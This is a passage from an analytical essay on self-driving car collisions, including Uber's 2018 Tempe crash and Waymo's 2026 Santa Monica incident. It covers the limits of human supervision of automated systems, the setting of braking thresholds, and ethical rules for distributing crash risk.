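| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
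| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around her no longer possible; one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ended; alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
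| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator took the steering wheel |

The car's sensors had detected her when she was more than 100 metres away. The software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency, mainly because of two features of its design. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification, so it treated her as newly detected after each change. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

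Once the software recognised the emergency, it waited a second before acting. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. The car was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. It hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

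Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. When the delay began, only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, and the woman was about 22 metres away, based on the NTSB's speeds. If the car had started braking then, within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h.

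The car had to start braking no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop short of her within the original limits. At that moment the software still classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and it did not detect an emergency until a full second later.

The car did not necessarily have to stop to avoid the woman, however. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The last moment at which the crash could be avoided therefore depended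 on her movement as well as on how well the car could brake.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and prosecutors later charged her. The agency also blamed Uber's poor assessment of the risks and weak supervision of its operators.

Uber had plenty of time to find the faults in the software. Its test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and to remove the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original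 moment of impact and did not hit her. Uber was testing its own repair and knew which crash the software had to prevent, but the changes did not require faster reactions or stronger brakes than the car already had.

### The 2026 collision in Santa Monica

In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian early, but the software failed to identify her correctly. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, appears to have reacted very quickly to a child it could not detect until the last moment, but it still hit her.

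According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8.30 a.m. and turned into a side street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between her vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

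Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph approach but has not published an impact speed, so the under-6-mph figure comes from Waymo alone. If both of Waymo's figures are right, the difference matters a great deal to the child, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

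Waymo did not name the model, but it has published one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how the company uses NIEON to test responses to other people's surprising actions. They say that no human driver performs at this level, since everybody looks away from the road at times. The model also gets the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a person would have to choose between them. In these respects, the model sets a higher standard for the machine than a human driver would.

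But the comparison starts when the danger appears and takes the approach speed as given. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He assumes that Waymo used something like NIEON and argues that such a model cannot show whether the car should have been more cautious before the child came into view. He points out that children running out from between cars are an ordinary part of the school run. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

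Waymo's own figures support him. If the car and the model driver would have braked equally hard, at 7 m/s², the gap between 6 mph and 14 mph corresponds to the car braking about 0.3 seconds earlier, which is a real advantage. But under the same assumptions, a car approaching at just under 16 mph and braking from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl. If the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to react, even the slower model driver would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. These simple calculations treat her as a fixed obstacle, and a full reconstruction could change the numbers. Still, they suggest that slowing down by a few miles an hour beforehand would have helped at least as much as the faster reaction.

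Whether 17 mph was too fast is still unsettled. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably over the 15 mph limit moments earlier, but it may have reached 17 mph only after leaving the slower zone. The NTSB's preliminary findings do not give the car's speed in that zone or determine a probable cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol have also reviewed the incident with the company.

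Video would help settle how much warning the car had. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release it so people could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

### Choices made before the emergency

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has opened an investigation that covers more than the car's reaction time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) asks whether the car used appropriate caution given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. That question matters even if the car kept to the speed limit, which can still be too fast for a street full of children. NHTSA will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to the limit.

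A car's position matters as well as its speed. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a robotaxi from Zoox, another self-driving company, hit a parked car's door as the driver was opening it. Zoox said the contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over. Someone who has just parked on a busy shopping street will probably get out soon, and a passing car can easily leave an extra metre of space when the next lane is empty.

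The choice of route comes even earlier, and Koopman suggests that a competent driver might have avoided the street outside the school altogether. This can't be a general solution, since people who live near schools also need taxis, and a car that detours around one school may pass another. Slowing down wherever someone might be hidden has a similar problem. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop within 3 metres at 10 mph, compared with more than 6 metres at 17 mph. But a robotaxi that drove past every row of parked cars at 10 mph would be very slow, and impatient drivers behind it might overtake dangerously.

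People can debate that trade-off in advance, using evidence. After the Tempe crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, which reduces braking distance by more than two-thirds. NHTSA officials, whose investigation covers an estimated 3,067 Waymo cars, can spend months deciding how fast those cars should pass a school, and parents can tell them what the street is like at 8:30 a.m.

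## Why human supervision cannot replace an appeal

A pedestrian cannot appeal before a car hits her, so lawmakers and companies often try to protect her by having a person supervise the machine. UNESCO's call for a final human decision assumes such a person, and Uber had one in the driver's seat in Tempe. This supervisor has to review a decision in a second or two, while a bank's reviewer can take a week. At best, the supervisor halts or corrects a bad decision in time. Even then, the pedestrian has not had an appeal, because the supervisor usually works for the company that runs the car and the pedestrian has no way to tell her anything.

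### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

People use "human oversight" for three quite different jobs.

| Role | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to judge the case before the point of no return | The facts of the case and the machine's proposal | The machine cannot act without her consent |
| Watching, with a power to veto | Enough to notice an error, understand it and respond | A continuous picture of the scene and of what the machine is about to do | A control that overrides the machine at once |
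| Setting the limits within which the machine acts | Days to months, before use | Evidence of how the machine performs across many cases | Power to restrict its use or refuse it |

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe similar roles as being in the loop, on the loop and in command.

Requiring a person to approve each action is unworkable in an emergency, because the request alone could use up the 0.8 seconds that a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. A veto avoids this delay because the machine doesn't have to wait for it, but it only helps if stopping the machine prevents the harm. In the mathematical model that Chiodo and colleagues use, a person who only monitors the machine has one power, an emergency stop that halts it with no output. This would stop a program from issuing a wrongful debt notice,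 but a car whose software halts at 50 km/h would still be moving at that speed.

A veto also works only against something the machine proposes to do, so a supervisor cannot veto a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian. She has to see the pedestrian, realise that the car is not going to stop, and brake herself, which leaves her less time than if she had been driving.

### How long people take to respond

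When a driver has to take over from an automated car, takeover time runs from the warning, or from the hazard itself, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The 520 average times from these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

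| Condition | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Low urgency | 3.95 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 seconds |
| High urgency (mostly 8 seconds or less to a collision) | 2.25 seconds |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 3.61 seconds |
| Driver not holding a device | 2.54 seconds |

Some of the long times are harmless. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. But a car doing 50 km/h covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. A supervisor who took the average time for urgent situations would not have touched the brake before the car reached the pedestrian.

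Drivers on real roads may be faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, from which they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. A driver who braked firmly after 1.14 seconds would still hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most here. The meta-analysis's standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the studies' averages differ, not how much individual drivers do. Liang and colleagues note that individual times are typically right-skewed, which means a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

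The laboratory figures may overstate how quickly a real supervisor would react. Participants were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and most studies tested people repeatedly. The averages also exclude people who never reacted. On the other hand, people in a simulator might react more slowly because they don't fear for their lives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, partly because a quick response can be a bad one, such as a violent swerve. They also found that people responded roughly 0.6 seconds faster when warned, but software that has failed to recognise a pedestrian can't give that warning.

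### The ten-second rule

International rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways give the driver much longer. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without further commands. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, and the car must suspend any film or other display she was using. The car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. UNECE's amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, at which a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

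Ten seconds is probably enough for most people to take back control of the car. Zhang and colleagues describe one review that judged it adequate and another that found anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Liang and colleagues doubt that any fixed period can suit everyone, because too little time makes drivers overreact and too much may lead them to mistake the request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver needs and add a margin.

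Whatever the right figure is, the ten seconds for the driver to take over are meant for events the system can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway, not for a person in the road. If a collision is imminent, Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or steer by itself, so even rules that rely on a human fallback don't rely on the driver in an emergency.

### Why attention fades

Takeover experiments mostly study people who expect something to happen within the hour. The supervisor of a reliable machine waits far longer. If a car averages 25 km/h in a city and needs her help once every 50,000 kilometres, she will watch it for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, before she is needed for perhaps two seconds. If the car needed help a tenth as often, she would wait about ten years.

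People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Inattention isn't simply laziness, because each uneventful trip gives the person supervising a self-driving car good reason to trust it a little more and check it a little less. She also gets less practice at driving. A camera can detect that she has looked away from the road, but it is much harder to detect that she is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

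Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge thought this was "an impossible task". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes the passage in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

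### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents from the Iraq war show that supervisors can fail even when they have more time than a driver has. The US Army's Patriot system fires at incoming missiles and aircraft, either automatically or when an operator approves. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery had received no reply to its electronic request for identification.

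According to the British Ministry of Defence's published findings, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their radar screen showed a symbol indicating a missile coming towards them. They had little other information because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting could have got the crew killed if the missile had been real.

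Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired. In his account, the officer had the authority to stop the launch but did not realise that the order would cause it.

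The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and recommended more operator involvement. That seems right for a system that sometimes gives its crew a minute to decide. A crew could use that minute to check the machine's classification if it had a second source of information, such as a data link showing where friendly aircraft were. Without one, it can do little to review the classification.

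### Supervisors without a workable role

Adding a person to a machine can also make things worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used to divide up work. Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness and assume she will bring only strengths. For example, requiring a person's consent before a car brakes would delay the braking without giving her time to exercise any judgment.

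Crootof and colleagues criticize regulators for seldom specifying what the human supervisor is for. She may be there to correct errors, to show respect for the people affected, to slow things down, or to give someone responsibility for the result. These purposes call for different arrangements, since a person needs time and information to correct errors but not to take responsibility. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no position on whether a human or a machine should make a given decision. They recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, which they say regulators have done with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

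The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes responsibility without real control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can keep a faulty system in use, because everyone treats the failure as the supervisor's. A supervisor who watches television on duty has still done something wrong, but so has a company that gives someone a job at which most people would eventually fail.

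In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, goes further than Crootof and colleagues. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and compared the duties they assign to human overseers with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggests that people cannot perform these duties reliably. He argues that the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame onto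 junior staff. His examples include judges and welfare officials, who often have hours or days to decide, so lack of time can't fully explain why oversight fails.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. For a carmaker, the analogous first stage would be to test safety drivers with realistic failures after long, uneventful shifts. If they usually braked too late, the company could not count them as a safeguard. This procedure would not save a pedestrian whom a car is about to hit, but it would stop regulators from relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

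### Equipping operators to disagree

Many supervisors work with poor tools, so it is too early to conclude that they are useless. EDPS, which is sceptical of token supervision, draws four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS separately tells organisations to allow enough time for review. A safety driver with a brake pedal and honest intentions meets most of the four conditions, but her employer cannot give her more time than the car takes to reach a pedestrian.

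Some philosophers of technology have a more specific proposal, which they call operator contestability. Because the operator often can't tell whether the machine is right, they think designers should supply "defeaters", or information that gives her a reason to doubt its output. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in the present case, for instance because low sun is blinding a camera. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a second sensor's detection of a person on a road the software has classified as empty.

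The Tempe crash is a rough test of whether an alarm can help a driver intervene in time. The software changed its classification of the woman for the second time 4.2 seconds before impact, and an alarm could have sounded then. A driver who responded in 2.72 seconds would have braked about 1.5 seconds before impact, barely soon enough to stop. One who took 4.33 seconds would have responded after the collision. So a good alarm might have saved her, but only if the driver reacted at average speed or faster. It is also easy to choose the right alarm in hindsight. Classifications may change for many harmless objects, and a driver who hears frequent false alarms will soon ignore them.

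Another difficulty is that routing a rebutting defeater through a person in the last two seconds only adds delay. If a second sensor is reliable enough to justify an emergency stop, engineers should connect it directly to the brakes. Defeaters, which the Patriot crew lacked, are much more useful when there are minutes to spare.

Another approach is to keep the person driving. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and each senses the other's force through the wheel. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before they would hit an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with shared control and 21.2% when steering alone.

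George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted sooner when they shared the steering than when the automation steered alone until they took over. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of having enough control. This suggests that a supervisor's confidence is a poor measure of her ability. The participants were young, and because they knew the system might fail and met a failure on every automated drive, the experiment could not show how drivers react after a year without one. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

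Shared control seems to help in the time an emergency allows. But it works because the person never stops steering, and many robotaxis have nobody at the wheel.

### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies employ people who can see through a car's cameras from an office. These people mostly do not drive the cars, although passengers sometimes assume they do. Waymo's remote staff give advice when a car's software cannot reliably determine, for example, whether a road is closed or how to get around a badly parked lorry. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the advice. Remote staff can also talk to passengers and arrange for someone to collect a stranded car.

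A remote person also helps when police are directing traffic. Draft UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, would require automated cars to be able to respond to an officer's instructions. Manufacturers could meet this requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the car.

Like the loan refusal, all these situations leave time for a person to review the decision. The car can stop or is already stationary, and somebody can spend half a minute looking at the picture. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a remote supervisor is worse placed to respond than one in the driver's seat. If sending the video and returning a command added 0.3 seconds to the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers, a car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres before its brakes responded, even if the remote supervisor were already watching it. She probably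 would not be, because companies can run robotaxis economically only if each remote worker serves many cars.

### Work that people can do in time

People can supervise these machines well when they have minutes, weeks or months to do it. City officials and engineers can set limits before a car enters a street, such as a lower speed beside a school. A remote supervisor who learns that a street has flooded may be too late to stop the first car, but she can keep the rest of the fleet out. She needs authority as well as information, and a night-shift employee who needs three signatures to take cars off the road does not really have that authority.

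People are better at reviewing patterns than at watching for single errors. An engineer can learn little from one late stop, but may find after reviewing a hundred that the software is slow to recognise people pushing bicycles. A reviewer can compare cases, ask for more data and consult people who know the street, which a supervisor cannot do while the car is moving. Someone with the power to stop Uber's tests could have asked its operators about people crossing away from crosswalks, and checked how the software handled them, long before the crash.

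## How emergency decisions are made in advance

When a pedestrian steps into the road, a self-driving car has to calculate where she is, how fast she is moving and whether it can stop. Engineers, companies and regulators made most of the other decisions months earlier. They chose what level of confidence the software needs before it brakes, how hard it brakes, whether it may swerve and how much each person's safety counts. These choices make up the car's advance rule, meaning the instruction, threshold or trained behaviour that is fixed before use and determines what the machine does in an emergency. In principle, a pedestrian can contest this rule before the car reaches her street.

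### Rules, weights and training data

Some advance rules are explicit instructions. As Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico*, the UN's motorway rules, Regulation 157, allow a car facing an imminent crash to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and everybody else, does not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Anyone can read this rule and argue that it is wrong. Hübner and White (2018) add in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that fixed constraints make a car's behaviour easier for other drivers to predict and easier to explain after a crash. But to follow the rule, the car must estimate how safe each manoeuvre would be, and outsiders cannot see that calculation by reading the regulation.

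Many self-driving cars generate a large number of possible paths, score each one for danger, delay and discomfort, and take the path with the lowest total. Much of the decision is therefore made in advance, when developers choose how much weight to give each item. Someone who reads the weights can learn little from them without seeing how the car behaves. For example, doubling the weight on discomfort might change nothing on most streets but make the car brake later on one.

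A neural network learns from examples, such as recordings of people crossing roads, and the resulting rule is spread over millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A critic can ask what the examples contained and test how the finished system behaves. Hölzer points out that the examples may include too few people from some groups, and that a good average result can hide this unless the developer also tests by, say, skin tone or body size. Smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect, so children have a further disadvantage that better data can only partly correct.

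| Form of advance rule | Example | What an outsider can inspect | What she can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Never swerve onto the pavement | The wording, if somebody publishes it | Whether the rule is right |
| Cost weights | A pedestrian's risk counts as much as a passenger's | The numbers, and the choices they produce in simulations | The numbers, once she has seen their effects |
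| Training data | Recorded encounters with people crossing | The examples, and the results of tests | Missing examples, and poor results for some groups |

Most cars combine these forms, which makes their decisions harder to challenge. A group of cyclists might persuade a company to give their safety more weight, but one of its cars could still hit a cyclist because a neural network predicted that she would turn left.

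### How sure the car must be before it brakes

A car can only estimate the probability that someone is about to be in its way, so its makers have to decide how high that probability must be before the car acts. Setting this action threshold means balancing false alarms, in which the car brakes for nothing, against misses, in which it fails to brake for a real danger.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Assume for now that braking always prevents the harm. If the car brakes, it risks only a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If it carries on, it risks only a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Braking is the better choice when

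p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

If failing to brake for a real obstacle is 100 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore brake even when it is 98% sure that nothing is there. The threshold rises to about 9% if failing to brake is ten times as harmful, and falls to about 0.1% if it is a thousand times as harmful.

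No instrument can measure how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to brake for a false alarm. Most false alarms only jolt the passengers, but a few injure someone or cause a rear-end collision. A miss may kill someone. False alarms mostly affect passengers and following drivers, while misses harm pedestrians. A robotaxi company hears from its customers about needless braking every day, whereas serious misses are rare. A company left to itself therefore has some reason to set the braking threshold too high, and Uber had a similar motive for its one-second delay in Tempe.

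When braking would only reduce the harm, M stands for the part of the harm that braking would prevent. If braking late can prevent only half the harm, the threshold in the 100-to-1 case doubles to about 2%. The threshold keeps rising as the car gets closer, but when the danger is certain, the car should still brake if that would prevent enough harm to outweigh the jolt. Uber's rule against braking hard in unavoidable crashes did not account for the benefit of making an injury less severe.

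Even excellent detectors produce mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a real hazard, and a detector catches 99% of real hazards (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless encounters (its specificity). In 10,000 encounters, it will almost certainly catch the one real hazard. It will also raise a false alarm in 0.1% of the other 9,999, or about ten, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

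At a 1% threshold, the car should brake for all eleven alarms, because each has about a 9% chance of being real. But if hazards were ten times rarer, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and each alarm's chance of being real would be close to the 1% threshold. The same detector and threshold could therefore justify braking outside a school but not on an empty motorway. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires better sensing.

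### Acting sooner or sensing longer

Looking for longer is one way for a car to sense more accurately, but it delays the decision. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes this problem in a car with many sensors. One camera may show a pedestrian whom another cannot yet see, and reconciling the two takes time. A car that waits until all its sensors agree may decide too late. Cooper and Levy suggest that on an empty country road, with a possible pedestrian far ahead, the car can take longer and be more accurate. In a busy city it may do better to act on a rougher picture, since an extra half-second of checking could be catastrophic for someone who has just stepped into the road.

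Even a short delay before braking can cause a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds can stop in 18 metres. If it spends another 0.3 seconds checking, it needs 22 metres. That is still enough to avoid a pedestrian 25 metres away, but if she is 20 metres away, the car hits her at about 20 km/h when it would otherwise have stopped 2 metres short.

The car can also brake moderately while it checks. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. A false alarm is also much less harmful under moderate braking, so the threshold for it should be lower than for an emergency stop. A sensible advance rule might start slowing the car on weak evidence and brake hard only as the evidence grows.

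Cooper and Levy argue that the balance is a choice about how much safety to trade for other things, comparable to choices regulators already make in public health. They say regulators should not leave it to manufacturers as a technical detail. They do not say what the right balance is for any given street.

### Why a human driver's choice is different

A human driver also reacts in a second or so, perhaps badly, and a pedestrian he hits cannot appeal to any tribunal to reverse what he did. People have lived with this for over a century, so it is fair to ask why it should trouble anyone when the driver is a machine.

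One reply is that people planned the machine's choice. The philosopher Patrick Lin argues that we may forgive a driver for a bad instinctive reaction, but programmers have time to get the decision right and so bear more responsibility for it. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids make a similar point, which Kauppinen summarises in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* as the view that the people who program the car make their decisions before any emergency, through general settings.

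This reply works well for explicit rules and cost weights, but less well for a neural network. Nobody decided how the network would react to a woman pushing a bicycle, though somebody decided to release it without finding out how it would react. Human drivers also make some dangerous decisions in advance, which weakens the contrast between them and machines. For example, a man may set off drunk or drive past a school at 50 km/h, and the police can stop him before he hits anyone.

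Reviewing one advance rule is far more useful than reviewing one driver's habits, because a whole fleet repeats the rule. Suppose a flaw causes a dangerous error once every 10 million kilometres. A person with that flaw who drove 15,000 kilometres a year would probably never make the error. A fleet the size of Waymo's, with about 3,000 cars each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would make it about 30 times a year. An engineer who finds the flaw in the fleet's software can correct it in all the cars at once, which no one can do for weaknesses that human drivers share, such as poor night vision.

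The remaining reply, familiar from the law on police force, is that nobody at the company was panicking when it decided how its cars would behave. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, recalls a case that the jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915. A driver who can no longer stop will kill whoever is ahead of him, but he can steer left or right and kill somebody else instead. Kohler thought the law certainly should not punish him for steering. Kirchmair argues that this tells us whether to excuse one man afterwards, and that a legislator deciding in advance what thousands of cars should do faces a different question. That seems right, but it concerns blame. The pedestrian is no worse off than if a frightened human had hit her, and a machine that never panics may be less likely to hit her.

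The objection is correct about the crash itself, since the pedestrian loses the same thing whoever is driving. But the replies show that a machine's makers had a far better chance than a human driver to examine the decision beforehand. That is a good reason to hold the rule they set in advance to a higher standard, though it doesn't justify preferring human drivers if they kill more people.

### Who should bear an unavoidable risk

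Most philosophical writing about rules set in advance concerns crashes in which a self-driving car can only choose whom to endanger. In one of Kauppinen's examples, three friends racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck that cannot stop. The driver can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work after lunch. A self-driving car could be in the same position.

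A rule of minimising harm would send the car towards the man. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, whose argument Hübner and White examine, defend such a rule by appealing to self-interest. People don't know which position they will be in during a future crash. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people here has a three-in-four chance of being hit if the car goes straight on and a one-in-four chance if it swerves. Everyone therefore has reason to accept the rule in advance. Gogoll and Müller would also make it compulsory, because if owners could choose their own settings, each would do best by protecting themselves, and all would end up less safe than under the common rule.

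Hübner and White object that this reasoning would also justify a lottery imagined by the philosopher John Harris, in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever her organs would save two or more patients. The lottery would also improve everyone's odds of survival, but almost nobody would accept it. Hübner and White conclude that a car may minimise harm among the people already involved in a crash but must not save them by hitting someone uninvolved, such as a person on the pavement or in a café.

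The paper offers two meanings of "uninvolved" and doesn't choose between them. An uninvolved person could be someone who would be safe if the car took no action, or someone who has not accepted the risks of traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe where they are. A cyclist in the next lane is uninvolved in the first sense but involved in the second, so a programmer would have to pick one. The first sense is also hard to pin down for a car that is always steering, since a car that doesn't turn its wheel on a bend ends up on the pavement.

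Kauppinen agrees that the car should not hit the man, but his reason is that the three friends recklessly created the danger. In his companion example, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners onto an open road. The runners are not responsible for the danger, so he would have the driver steer towards the one pedestrian, which Hübner and White would forbid. To follow Kauppinen's principle, a car would have to determine why people were in the road. He concedes that cars cannot do this now and will not be able to soon.

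But he thinks they can apply the principle to their own users. Anyone who chooses to travel by car knows it might endanger others. He argues that if a freak failure leaves the car able only to hit a sunbather or plunge into a ravine, it should by default put more of the risk on the user. Since a careful user is only slightly responsible, he suggests the car might choose at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of risking the user's life and a one-in-five chance of risking the sunbather's.

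Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that the user isn't responsible, because he did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes the user's blame, but that his choice still created the risk. Kauppinen's argument is weaker for a child whose parents put her in a robotaxi, since she didn't make that choice. The rule could also cause more deaths than it prevents if it keeps people from buying safer cars. Hübner and White cite surveys in which most people praised cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but said they would not buy one.

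### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) turned several of these principles into working software. For each path the car might take, the planner estimates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, which is rated from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not age or gender.

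The planner first looks for paths that keep risk below a set maximum. If it finds any, it weighs risk against comfort and progress; otherwise, it considers only risk. The risk score is a weighted sum of the average risk, the inequality of risk between people and the worst harm anyone could suffer. Risk to people who are responsible for the danger counts for less.

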